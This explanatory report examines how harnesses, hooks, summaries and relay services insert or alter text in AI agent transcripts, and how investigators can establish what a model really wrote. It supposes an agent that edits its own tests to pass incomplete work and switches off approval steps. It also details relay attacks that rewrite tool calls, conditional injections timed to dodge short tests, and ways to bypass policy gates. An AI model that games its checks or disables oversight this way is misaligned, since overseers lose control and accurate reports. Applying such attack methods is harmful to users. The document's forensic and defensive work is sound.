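# Establishing which text an AI model actually produced in agent transcripts

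## How an agent transcript is put together and who writes each part

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands and searching the web. An agent transcript is the stored record of one run. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, it typically contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. A tool call is structured text that the model produces to have the surrounding software do something, such as run a command.

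People read transcripts to find out how a model behaves, such as whether it refused a task, gave up, hid a mistake or broke something. Several programs write into the same file as the model, some of them under the model's name, and the layout often doesn't show where their text ends and the model's begins. Readers usually attribute everything under the model's name to the model, which is right for much of a typical file but wrong for the text these programs added.

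### The loop between model, harness and tools

A language model only produces text, and a program called the harness turns that text into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) says that the harness builds each request, runs the tools, controls which actions the model may take without asking permission, stores the conversation and recovers from failures.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the person's message, and sends it to the provider, the organisation that runs the model. The provider's server converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and samples new tokens from the model. If the result is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The cycle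 ends when the model produces a message for the person without another tool call.

The model keeps no memory between these requests. Codex resends the full conversation each time, and the interface to Anthropic's model Claude works the same way by default. The model's only record of its earlier output is therefore what the harness sends back to it.

A relay often sits between the harness and the provider. It is a service that forwards requests and responses, for instance so that a company can use one account for many models. Codex can work through a relay because the address it sends requests to is a setting. A relay can read what it forwards and so can change it, and some relays have done so.

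The harness also keeps the record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in each one. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote that too. The team used a language model for the audit, which cited a file and line for each verdict, and a second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen.

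### How labelled messages become one sequence

The provider receives a list of messages, each with a role and content. The common roles are "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. A language model continues a sequence of tokens, so software first converts the list into one sequence using a fixed template.

*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, shows the templates for two models fine-tuned from the same base. The Mistral-7B-Instruct template puts an opening and a closing marker around each user message. The Zephyr-7B template puts a marker with the speaker's role before every message. After the last message, a template can add a marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

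The word "assistant" is a value in a data field, filled in by whichever program builds the message list. A reply that the model sampled and a sentence that a programmer typed yield the same kind of tokens in the same place. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and includes an example in which the caller wrote one. If a request contains several assistant messages in a row, Anthropic's interface combines them into one turn, so a harness's sentence and a model's sentence can appear side by side with no boundary marked between them. The label "user" is no more reliable, since Codex uses it for a description of the working folder that no person typed.

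A model's own account of which earlier text it wrote is weak evidence, and it varies with the question and the material. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted foreign text into models' turns as reasoning cut off in mid-sentence, as the first 25 or so words of an answer, and as a complete earlier reply. They then asked each model whether any of the earlier assistant text came from outside. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 55 to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. It never labelled unaltered text as foreign in that test, and under the most helpful questioning it identified 95% of the altered reasoning. On records of programming tasks, however, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled nearly everything as foreign, including most of its own successful runs.

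### Sampled text and inserted text

To say that a model wrote a passage is to say that software drew the passage, token by token, from the model's probability distribution. At each step the model computes a score ℓ(v) for every token v in its vocabulary V, and the scores become probabilities:

p(v | text so far) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)), summing over all tokens w in V.

The provider's software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Text produced this way during the current turn is sampled text. Inserted text also appears in the model's turn, but the model did not sample it during that turn. For example, if one model sampled a reply yesterday and a harness gives it to another model today as that model's own history, the reply is now inserted text.

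The smallest common case is the prefill, an opening that the caller writes for the model to continue. In Anthropic's example, the caller follows a multiple-choice question with the opening "The answer is (". The model returns the letter C, and the caller's code joins the two pieces. The model sampled only one letter of the line that goes into the record. Anthropic's interface accepts prefills for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for later ones. Hugging Face's software still supports them for open models, including in the separate field that holds a model's reasoning. Providers can also write the opening. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the interface prefills the assistant message when a caller forces a tool call, although several of the newest Claude models no longer accept forced calls.

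Required formats are a harder case because the model does take part in producing the text. If the caller requires JSON, a standard notation for structured data, with certain fields, software compiles that requirement into a grammar. Before each token is drawn, the software sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes this kind of constrained sampling, along with an extra system prompt that the provider adds to explain the format. Where the grammar permits only one token, that token has probability 1 whatever the model computed. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) estimates that the model has zero bits of freedom at such points, compared with close to log₂|V| bits per token where nothing constrains it, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Some engines can work out the longest string that the grammar forces at a given point,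 which *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) calls the jump-forward string. The value of a field in a tool call is therefore usually evidence about the model, but the field's name often isn't.

The constraint also affects the tokens the model does choose. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that sampling under such a mask generally differs from taking the model's unconstrained answers and keeping those that fit the format. Suppose a model begins 60% of its answers with A and 40% with B, and would complete the format in a tenth of the A cases and nine tenths of the B cases. Of the unconstrained answers that fit, 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%, begin with B. The mask allows both openings, so B still comes up only 40% of the time, and the mask then forces the A answers into a format the model would seldom have given them.

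### Four questions about a transcript

Whether a transcript is genuine is really four questions, and a record can fail on any one of them while passing on the rest.

The origin of a piece of text is whoever or whatever wrote it. A harness that stores its own error notice under the label "assistant" records the wrong origin, even if nobody has edited the file, no entry is missing and every command ran as recorded.

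Integrity means that the text has not changed since it was written. Suppose a model writes "the test did not pass" and someone later deletes "not". The remaining words are all the model's, every entry is still in its place, and the commands ran as recorded, but the sentence now means the opposite of what the model wrote.

A transcript can be incomplete even when nothing in it is false, as Dai and colleagues found with SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for programming tasks. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply, requested a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

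Execution fidelity is whether the recorded action is the one the software carried out. A harness might save the model's command word for word but run it in the wrong folder. Joshi describes a less obvious failure in harnesses that start reading a file while the model's reply is still arriving. If the reply is then refused, the harness may report the read as "not run" when it did run.

### An eight-entry example

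The following transcript is an invented example of an agent working on a website's code. The agent's harness connects to the model provider through a relay, and the model accepts prefills.

| Entry | Label | What the record holds | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | A summary of forty older messages | A model, in a separate request, following the harness's instructions for summaries |
| 2 | user | A request to repair a failing date test, then a reminder to keep replies short | The person wrote the request, the harness the reminder |
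| 3 | assistant | The word "Plan:" and two sentences about inspecting the build folder | The harness wrote "Plan:", the model sampled the two sentences |
| 4 | assistant (tool call) | A command that deletes the build folder | The model sampled a command that lists the folder; the relay put the deletion in its place |
| 5 | tool | A note that the command finished without output | The harness, because the command printed nothing |
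| 6 | assistant | A notice that the connection failed | The harness |
| 7 | user | A request to carry on | The person |
| 8 | assistant | An apology for deleting the build folder and an offer to restore it | The model sampled all of it |

Four of the eight entries are labelled "assistant", but the apology is the only one the model wrote in full. It is also the most misleading entry. The harness had sent the deletion command back to the model as part of the history, so the model treated the command as its own and accepted the blame. An investigator would see a destructive command followed by a confession, and any test of origin would confirm that the model wrote the confession.

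The harness ran exactly the command it recorded, so execution fidelity holds for the deletion. Integrity holds if measured from when the harness saved the file, but not if measured from when the model sampled its reply, because the command changed between those two points.

When a summary replaces forty messages in a transcript, the originals may be lost permanently. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes summaries that Claude writes on the provider's server and summaries that callers generate with their own summariser and send as ordinary messages. OpenAI's compaction produces an opaque item that people are not meant to read. Even a readable summary can lose the record of who said what, as Dabirsiaghi found in several coding agents (*Compaction Laundering*, 2026).

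A file can also contain more than the model received. With the settings in Anthropic's *Context editing*, the server clears old tool results before the prompt reaches the model, so the caller's copy may still contain a warning that is no longer in the model's prompt. In *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, the harness itself shortens tool results, later replaces old ones with placeholders, and adds a temporary status line to every request.

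### Hashes, codes, signatures and chains

Cryptography can answer parts of these questions. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits for the common SHA-256. The same text always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one, so a reader who has kept the value can detect any later change. But hashing needs no secret, so anyone who alters a text can also compute its new hash. A message authentication code adds a secret key, and only holders of the key can make or check the code. Since both sides hold the same key, a third party cannot tell from the code which of them made it. A digital signature uses two keys. The signer signs with a secret key and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them.

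Someone could save a reply with a valid signature and present it a week later as new. To prevent this, the checker sends a nonce, a fresh random number used only once, with the request, and the signer must include it in the text it signs.

A hash chain protects the order of a whole record. Each entry eₙ gets a value computed from the entry and the value before it, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), so a change to an early entry alters every value after it. The reader needs a trustworthy copy of the latest value from somewhere else, because whoever keeps the file could otherwise edit an entry and recompute the chain, or cut entries off the end. A chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when it was first written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by the coding harness aider, then made aider falsify the record as it ran. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence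 the model never produced in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

### What monitors, evaluators and investigators infer

A monitor is a person or program that reads a run in progress and can raise an alarm or stop it. It infers danger and often intent. In the example above, a monitor would be right to block the deletion no matter who wrote the command, but wrong to conclude that the model was trying to destroy data. Oversight can also make it harder to tell who wrote what. Wang and colleagues point out that editing, replacing or resampling the outputs of an untrusted model is a basic part of AI control, the use of safeguards meant to work even if a model is hostile. The model then reads a history containing text it did not originally produce.

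Evaluators use transcripts to infer a model's stable traits and abilities. The AI Security Institute studied 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and two made tool calls in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required one every turn. These rates describe the model only if the model wrote the refusals itself and the harness saved every tool call. In the same study, another agent set off the provider's policy detector in 30% of its attempts, a rate that depends on the provider's filter as well as the model.

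Evaluators must also know which model they tested. The saved records behind *Scientific Agents* (2026), a study of system prompts for scientific tasks, list the relay OpenRouter and a Gemini model but not a fixed version of that model. Nobody kept the outgoing requests. Evaluation software can also add text to a transcript. Wang and colleagues found that Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, had put hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue to authorship, and removing them substantially changed the results.

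Investigators infer causes and blame afterwards. Dai and colleagues gave agents' records to three language-model examiners, which named the underlying software fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. Detecting a false record was much harder. When 115 records each had one careful alteration, two examiners each flagged 49% of the altered copies, along with 5% and 20% of the clean ones. The third flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean ones. A majority vote of human readers caught 37% of the altered copies. The examiners also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that something other than the agent's own words supported.

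## A coding agent's session file: text the surrounding software adds

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves each session on the user's machine as a text file with one JSON object per line. Anthropic doesn't publish the format, so detailed descriptions come from people who have built tools to read it. *Claude Code Adapter*, from the open-source monitoring project Apache SkyWalking, is based on about 2,970 files and 365,825 records from one developer's machine. Most of its counts cover Claude Code versions 2.1.220 to 2.1.251. The frequencies could differ on other machines, and newer versions may store things differently.

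### Two layers in one line

The field names follow two spelling conventions. Pearce explains in *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line* that names with underscores, such as stop_reason, generally belong to the message format of Anthropic's interface, while names with internal capitals, such as parentUuid, belong to the harness. A line for a model's reply therefore has an outer layer with the session, time and working folder, and an inner "message" with the role, the model's name, the text and any tool calls.

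A tool's output appears in a line of type "user" because the harness has to return it to the model in either the user or the assistant role. The harness often stores a second copy of the output next to that message, in a field called toolUseResult, which the model never receives. The two copies can differ. Apache SkyWalking found that the harness's copy was about 28 KB longer where Claude Code had shortened a long output for the model.

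The spelling shows which format a field follows, but not who wrote its contents. The harness can fill in a complete "message" by itself.

### Notices in the assistant's role

When the harness writes a notice under the label "assistant", it puts `<synthetic>` in place of the model's name. According to Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Glossary*, no model produced such a record. The connection notice in the invented example above would carry this marker. In the files from the developer's machine, 122 records carried it, and their message identifiers had a different form from those of the 184,330 records that came from a model. The notice is an addition, so there is no earlier version of it to recover.

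Software that reads the file can still confuse the model's text with text the harness added. Claude Code spreads one reply over 2.09 lines on average, so the software has to reassemble it. Grouping the lines by message identifier is safer than grouping them by request identifier, because a synthetic record can reuse the identifier of a real request, and the harness's notice then becomes part of the model's reply. Converting the file to another format carries a similar risk. Transluce's *Transcript*, the format of an analysis tool for agent runs, holds messages under the roles user, assistant, system and tool, with optional metadata. An importer that copies only the role and the text turns a harness notice into an ordinary assistant message.

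### Reminders and other additions to the user's turn

Lines of type "user" hold what people typed, what tools returned and what the harness wrote in the user's role. The harness's text is flagged isMeta, while a typed prompt normally has an origin field with the value "human". The harness also adds other text, such as reminders, in separate lines of type "attachment". Apache SkyWalking counted about 21,000 of these lines, in 32 kinds.

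Some attachments contain text that a person typed. If a person sends a message while the agent is working, Claude Code may store it only as an attachment. A third of all human messages in the files existed nowhere else, so a reader who skips attachments misses instructions that people gave. Of 1,558 attachments of this kind, 960 were human input and 598 were automatic notices that a task had finished. A second field, the command mode, distinguishes the two, and a reader who ignores it will attribute the notices to a person.

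Many reminders come from hooks, programs that a user, an organisation or a plugin registers to run at set points in a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code wraps a hook's text in a system reminder and inserts it into the conversation without showing it as a chat message. The session file keeps the text. When someone resumes the session, Claude Code usually replays the saved reminder instead of running the hook again, so the model may read an outdated time or file version.

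A hook can block a person's prompt or add text beside it but can't replace it, so the person's own words remain unchanged. A blocked prompt may stay in the file even though the model never received it.

Apache SkyWalking compared captured requests with session files and found that the first user message in a request began with a block of 8,338 characters that has no line of its own in the session file. The block contained an instruction file, the user's email address and the date, and it can reach about 40 KB if the project has its own instruction file. Attachments preserve most of the underlying data but not the block as the model read it. Other reminders come after the prompt if one interface option is on and before it if the option is off, but the file doesn't record the setting. Session files from versions 2.1.259 to 2.1.286 include the system prompt and the tool descriptions, which older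 files lack, but not the complete request.

### Summaries that replace older turns

When a conversation nears the model's length limit, Claude Code has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. The session file marks this with a boundary record, followed by the summary in a "user" line with the flag isCompactSummary. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then re-reads up to five recently changed files. Their contents enter the conversation without a new request from the model.

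Claude Code only appends to the session file, so the original messages normally remain above the compaction boundary. They are more useful to an investigator than the opaque item that OpenAI's compaction produces. According to a blog post that Claude (2026) wrote at a developer's request, compaction sometimes also starts a new session file, so earlier and later turns may be in different files.

The older record is not always intact. Just before a boundary, Claude Code can write a block of earlier lines a second time. Apache SkyWalking found 1,533 such pairs. The messages in each pair were identical, but the harness's detailed copy of the tool output was smaller in 430 of the second copies and never larger. A reader who keeps only the latest version of each line therefore loses evidence. The boundary records also referred to five messages that were not on the disk.

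Claude Code also deletes old sessions, after 30 days by default. The developer's prompt history listed 345 sessions, and 330 of them no longer had a transcript.

### Reports from subagents

A subagent is a separate model run that the main agent starts for part of a task, with its own conversation and file. Anthropic states that only the subagent's summary and a small amount of metadata return to the main conversation. The summary appears there as a tool result in a "user" line, so a reader may mistake the model's conclusions for a program's output.

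If the subagent works in the background, the first result only acknowledges that it has started, and a later notice reports that it has finished. The file marks both. The call's result usually contains an identifier that leads to the subagent's file. According to Pearce's *What launched this turn?*, each assistant line in that file also gives the subagent's type.

The full record of a session is a folder of files. When subagents are part of a scripted workflow, a separate file, called a journal, records the value each one returned. Apache SkyWalking examined 2,436 results in these journals and found that 2,353 appeared nowhere else. In 12 of 41 session folders, the main transcript was gone but the subagents' files remained.

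### Hooks that change a call or its result

Hooks can also replace text. According to Anthropic, a hook that runs before a tool can return new arguments, which Claude Code uses in place of the ones the model wrote. If a model asks to delete one folder and a faulty hook substitutes the path of another, the tool deletes a folder the model never asked to delete.

The session file is weak evidence about whether a hook changed a tool call's arguments. Apache SkyWalking's glossary lists no marker for a rewritten call, and its adapter found no separate record of what the tool executed. The file has only the call and the result, so if a hook changed the arguments, the recorded call can match what the model wrote or what the tool ran, but not both. To determine what the model wrote, an investigator needs the provider's response as the harness received it. Claude Code can save every request and response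 in a separate folder, but only if someone turned that on before the run.

The harness adds text to some of the model's tool calls. When the model presents a plan for approval, its call is typically empty, and Claude Code fills in the plan from a file before any hook receives the call. Hooks can also add answers to a question the model asked the user, and those answers then appear among the arguments of the model's call.

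An argument rewritten by a hook can later become sampled text. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic check reviews each tool call as the model wrote it, before the hook's change, so Claude Code may refuse the changed call. The model can then issue the call again with the hook's arguments, which the check now reviews. The model has now sampled those arguments, although they originally came from the hook.

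Another kind of hook runs after the tool and replaces the result before the model reads it. The glossary lists no marker for this either. Claude Code's optional telemetry, a separate export of measurements, captures the original output, and the replacement doesn't undo anything the tool did to files or remote services. Display hooks are less of a problem because they change only what appears on the screen, not the session file or the text the model reads. A user's screenshot may therefore differ from an accurate transcript.

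### The Hermes Labs audit

Counting records without checking which program wrote them can give badly wrong results. In *Precise Records, Unstable Meanings*, Bosch (2026) audited the records of a coding-agent system for Hermes Labs, a reliability engineering firm. The records covered twelve weeks and included 41,495 transcript files and six other data streams.

One stream, a ledger of claims, had 28,055 rows. Software generated 27,938 of them (99.6%) as automatic retrieval-related events, so the row count does not measure the agents' work. The other 117 rows were of mixed kinds and did not establish that the agents had completed tasks or reached correct results.

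A transcript file's time span can also overstate how long an agent worked, because a gap may only mean that a person came back later. Eighty-seven files spanned more than eight hours, but 46 of them fell below eight hours when Bosch removed just the longest gap from each. One Claude Code file on the developer's machine contained a pause of 659 hours, about 27 days. The system's anomaly detector flagged 20,860 of 31,904 scored turns, or 65%, but nobody had labelled the turns independently, so the figure measures how often the detector fired, not how often the agents failed.

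The audit covers one deployment, and the ledger was a product of that particular setup, so the audit's percentages for automatic records can't be generalized to other systems. The audit does show that a very large and precise set of records can fail to support the obvious reading. Bosch proposes eight checks to make before basing a claim on such records, starting with which program produced them.

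### A standard record of the harness

A reader who knows how the harness was set up can at least tell which kinds of inserted or altered text to expect. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a standard record of which model ran in which harness. It argues that a model's name does not identify the system that acted, since the same model scored 2% on a set of programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another.

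Definitions of the harness vary. *Harness Engineering*, a source-code study of eleven coding agents, *Harness Engineering* (2026), counts everything except the model. Gertler and colleagues also leave out the environment the agent works on, such as the code it edits. They divide the rest into eight components:

- planning and control of the loop
- context and memory
- tools
- standing instructions
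- the sandbox, which limits what the agent's code can reach
- permissions
- checks and logs
- the management of running processes, including retries and time limits

For each release, the record would describe these components and give the harness's exact version, the model used in each role and the parts that may change. For each run, it would add the starting configuration, every material change and the final state. Each change entry would include the old and new values, who requested the change, who authorised it and how long it lasted. Claude Code does not produce these run records, but its logs allow a partial reconstruction.

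The log of changes matters because some agents can edit their own harness. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then switches off the approval step for that tool. A description of the harness from the day of release would include none of these changes.

The record would indirectly help establish who wrote a passage. If it listed a hook that rewrites commands, an investigator would know that the commands in the transcript may differ from what the model wrote. The record would not show which commands the hook had changed, because the proposal by design does not require an entry for every model output or tool call.

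The harness would still be writing the record of its own behavior, and Gertler and colleagues accept that an agent that can disable an approval could also leave the change out of the record. They want the log stored where the agent can't write to it, a check at startup of which program is recording, sequence checks that expose gaps, and regular comparison with a configuration that someone else has observed. They concede that protected storage can't prove that the log is complete or that the recorded action is the one that ran. The hash chains in the falsified aider records all verified, which shows that a harness can produce a misleading log that is still intact.

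The objection is decisive when someone has built or altered a harness to deceive. It is weaker when the harness is merely undocumented, which explains most of the difficulties in Claude Code's files. The files have no place to record a reminder's position or a hook's presence, and a record written by the harness itself would fix much of that. In a dispute where the harness's operator has something to hide, only the independent comparison would add evidence, and the proposal leaves others to build it.

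A harness can record the wrong model even if it accurately logs what it receives. It has the name of the model it requested and the name returned in the response, but if a relay has changed the response, the harness will copy the relay's version into the file.

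## Relay services that changed what the model returned

Many people use a relay to pay less or to reach a model that its provider doesn't sell in their region. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, encrypts the harness's connection to the relay and, separately, the relay's connection to the provider, so the text is unencrypted inside the relay.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical relay handles a request. The relay decrypts the request, checks the caller's account, picks one of its several provider accounts, attaches that account's key and forwards the request to the provider over a second connection. The reply returns the same way. During each request, the relay therefore holds the instructions, the files the agent has read and the tool calls in plain text, including any passwords they contain. It doesn't break any encryption, because the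 user chose it as the endpoint.

Relays can also forward to other relays. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, give the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller buys from an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, which forwards to the company hosting the model. All of them can read and change the traffic, but the developer's harness has only the reseller's address.

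### Why the harness runs an altered tool call

Before running a tool call, the harness checks that the tool exists, that the arguments fit the required format and, depending on its settings, that it has permission to run the call. None of these checks verifies who wrote the call.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a response into the prose x, which the developer reads, and the action fields c, which the harness executes. On a direct connection, only the provider could have supplied c. A relay can replace it, and the harness executes any well-formed replacement c′ exactly as it would have executed c.

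Liu and colleagues used their own relay to alter tool calls sent to four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code. None of the programs checked whether a response had been changed, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper. The altered calls were always in a valid format, except when the relay changed the name of a software package, in which case 99.6% were valid. These figures show only that the programs could read the altered calls. A permission prompt or a sandbox might still have blocked the calls.

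Prompt injection can do similar damage, but it works by manipulating the model. An attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, and the model then writes a harmful command. A transcript that attributes the command to the model is correct, and the command is evidence of how easily the model can be misled. A relay that changes the response acts after the model has finished writing, so a harmful command it inserts isn't evidence about the model, and training the model to resist manipulation doesn't help.

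Luo and colleagues compared changing a model's response at the relay with direct prompt injection, using five models on Agent Security Bench, a set of agent tasks under attack. Changing the response redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks, and direct prompt injection did so in 42.6%. They caution that the two rates aren't directly comparable, because prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, while the relay changes the response after the model has produced it.

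A relay can also change the request on its way to the provider, and doing so succeeded in 98.9% of the same tasks. The model then writes the harmful command itself, but in answer to a request the user never sent. The transcript correctly records the model as the command's author but records the wrong request.

### Relays that rewrote commands

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid relays from Shopify storefronts and the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account with each and ran a sandboxed agent through it on realistic command-line tasks. The sandbox executed every tool call the relay returned, while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent classified the suspicious runs as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.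 The researchers also planted credentials in the traffic, including Amazon cloud keys whose use they could monitor.

| Behavior | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two conditional relays behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other changed tool calls only when the harness was running commands without asking for approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. A short test would have missed both, so nine is a minimum for this sample. The true number could also be higher because the researchers saw only what each relay delivered, and they counted a relay only if it turned a call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled. They would probably not have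 counted a relay that quietly weakened a line of code.

The sample does not represent relays in general, because most of its relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates dominated the free group, and the study left out enterprise services. One case among 28 is too few to show whether paying makes a difference. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed injection in 3,332 responses from 20 relays, although their isolated requests might not have triggered attacks aimed at working agents.

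An honest relay can become dangerous if it depends on an insecure one. Liu and colleagues set up deliberately insecure relays as decoys on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses, and other people's relay traffic soon began to pass through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and 440 Codex sessions, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the harness ran commands without asking for approval, so a simple rewrite of the model's output could have changed what it executed. The people running the sessions could not have seen that their traffic passed through the decoys.

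An organisation that hosts its own relay avoids relying on an outside operator, but the relay software can still be compromised. In March 2026 attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a relay program that many organisations host themselves. The inserted code could access every request and response on the affected systems, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

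### Policy gates, screening and logs

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user can set up without the provider's help. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* points out that all the results come from synthetic samples the researchers generated with their own scripts.

A policy gate blocks shell commands that download from unapproved domains or install unapproved packages. In the test, it stopped all 1,000 altered calls and wrongly blocked 1% of 1,000 harmless ones. But a simulated attacker who knew how the gate worked got past it every time.

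Anomaly screening scores each tool call on signs such as risky shell patterns. At a setting that wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, it caught 89% of ordinary injections but only about half of the package substitutions and half of the conditional attacks. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the ordinary injections and almost none of the package substitutions.

The third defence is an append-only log of each request and response, with the relay's address and a hash of the response as it arrived. The log helps an investigator work out which sessions went through a relay and what the relay delivered, but it doesn't block anything. It also can't establish what the model wrote, because the relay may have changed the response before it was hashed.

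### Four coding agents behind a dishonest relay

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) studied what coding agents did as a result of altered responses. It tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues, with Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi-2.7 Code and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4 as the underlying models.

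The team wrote 400 harmful tool calls by hand, 100 each for running malicious code, writing faulty code, stealing data and compromising software dependencies. Testing each call on three tasks gave 1,200 runs per configuration. Each run contained one injected call at a randomly chosen turn. To separate the relay's effect from the model's normal variation, the team recorded the provider's responses in a clean run and replayed them with a change at the chosen turn.

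The crudest injections replaced the whole response with just a tool call, while the subtlest regenerated the response so that its explanation matched the harmful call. In their most permissive modes, the four agents blocked none of the injected calls.

The more restrictive modes in the test did no better. Claude Code's plan mode relies on instructing the model to stay read-only, which has no effect on a call the relay inserts after the model has answered. Some agents have a second model review commands, but the review requests went through the same relay. The study left out Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks a person for approval, so the result doesn't apply to someone who reads each command before allowing it.

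The attacks had little effect on whether the agent completed its task. With Claude Code, the success rate fell by 0.91 percentage points for each DeepSeek model and by about 7.3 points for each of the other two models. A user who looked only at the finished work would often have had no reason to suspect an attack.

Fu and colleagues then added defences to Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An approved list of domains and packages stopped between 30.8% and 44.1% of the injected calls, depending on how subtle the calls were. Liu and colleagues' gate had stopped 100%, but it was tested only on the kinds of downloads and installations it was built to check. Many of the calls in Fu and colleagues' study wrote or edited files, and a deliberately introduced bug may involve no domain or package at all.

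Review by a separate model stopped between 39.1% and 64.4% of the attacks, even though the harness contacted the reviewer without going through the relay. Harmless calls made up between 9% and 53% of what the reviewing models blocked, and between 30% and 44% of what the approved list blocked. The study covered only three tasks and ran each combination once, so these rates may not apply to other projects. It also did not measure how common such attacks are.

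### What the investigator finds afterwards

In one of Fu and colleagues' runs, an agent was fixing a false alarm in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code. It made a plan, read the relevant rule and looked at the tests. At the fourth turn, the relay inserted a command that downloaded a script from the internet and ran it, and the harness executed the command without review. In the transcript, the model appears to interrupt the repair to run code from an unknown source. An investigator might call this sabotage, or search the project's files for a nonexistent prompt injection.

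The harness's own records may contain nothing that contradicts that reading. In a Claude Code session file, an inserted call would normally appear under the real model's name, not the `<synthetic>` marker, because the harness received it as part of a model response. A hook that logs commands before they run would also log the altered command. The harness then sends the call back to the model as part of the conversation history, and the model may explain or apologise for it, as in the invented example of the deleted build folder.

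Luo and colleagues demonstrated a less conspicuous change while using Claude Code to repair Django, a framework for building websites. The model wrote a correct fix, but the relay altered one line so that web pages would no longer neutralise hostile input. Claude Code applied the altered fix, the tests passed, and the agent reported success. The same thing happened with all five models. The altered line was visible in the code change, but it looked deliberate.

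On APPS, a collection of programming problems, 62.4% of the altered solutions passed the public tests, compared with 65.4% of the unaltered ones. Of the altered solutions that passed, 99.7% contained the planted weakness. Someone who later found such a flaw would probably attribute it to poor coding by the model.

### Evidence that could clear the model

The best evidence would be the provider's stored copy of the response. If that copy has a harmless command where the transcript has a harmful one, the model did not write the harmful command in that turn. If the two match, the relay didn't change the response. This check matters because people could wrongly blame a relay for something the model wrote. Liu and colleagues caught only nine dishonest relays out of 428, in a part of the market where trouble was likely, so the presence of a relay is weak evidence that it changed the response.

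The investigator also needs the provider's copy of the request. If the relay altered the request, the stored response will contain the harmful command, and only the stored request will show why the model wrote it.

The provider's copy of the next request can also reveal an alteration. The harness normally resends the conversation, so that request should include the altered call as an earlier message from the model. If the call differs from what the provider sent one turn before, something outside the provider changed it. The comparison doesn't show whether the harness or a relay made the change, or which relay it was. A relay could also hide the difference by restoring the original call in the history it forwards.

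The provider's records may be difficult to get. With the kind of relay that Xie and colleagues describe, requests go through the relay operator's account, so the user has no account under which to ask the provider for the records. The operator could ask, but it is the party suspected of changing the responses. A user whose own key the relay forwards has a better chance of getting them, as long as the provider stored the responses and hasn't deleted them. The request identifiers in the transcript may not help to find the right record, because the relay could have changed them too. If the relay sent the request to a different company's model, the provider named in the transcript will have no record of it.

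Even the provider's records may not reveal who sent a request. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it for 100 million tokens. The provider's logs did not always show whether the requests came from a relay operator, an unrelated user, or a longer chain of relays.

A stored copy is also useful evidence only to people who trust the provider, which may prefer that the relay be at fault. If providers signed their original responses, later changes would be detectable, but Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls. Xie and colleagues propose instead to run the part of the relay that handles plain text in protected hardware, where the operator can't alter it.

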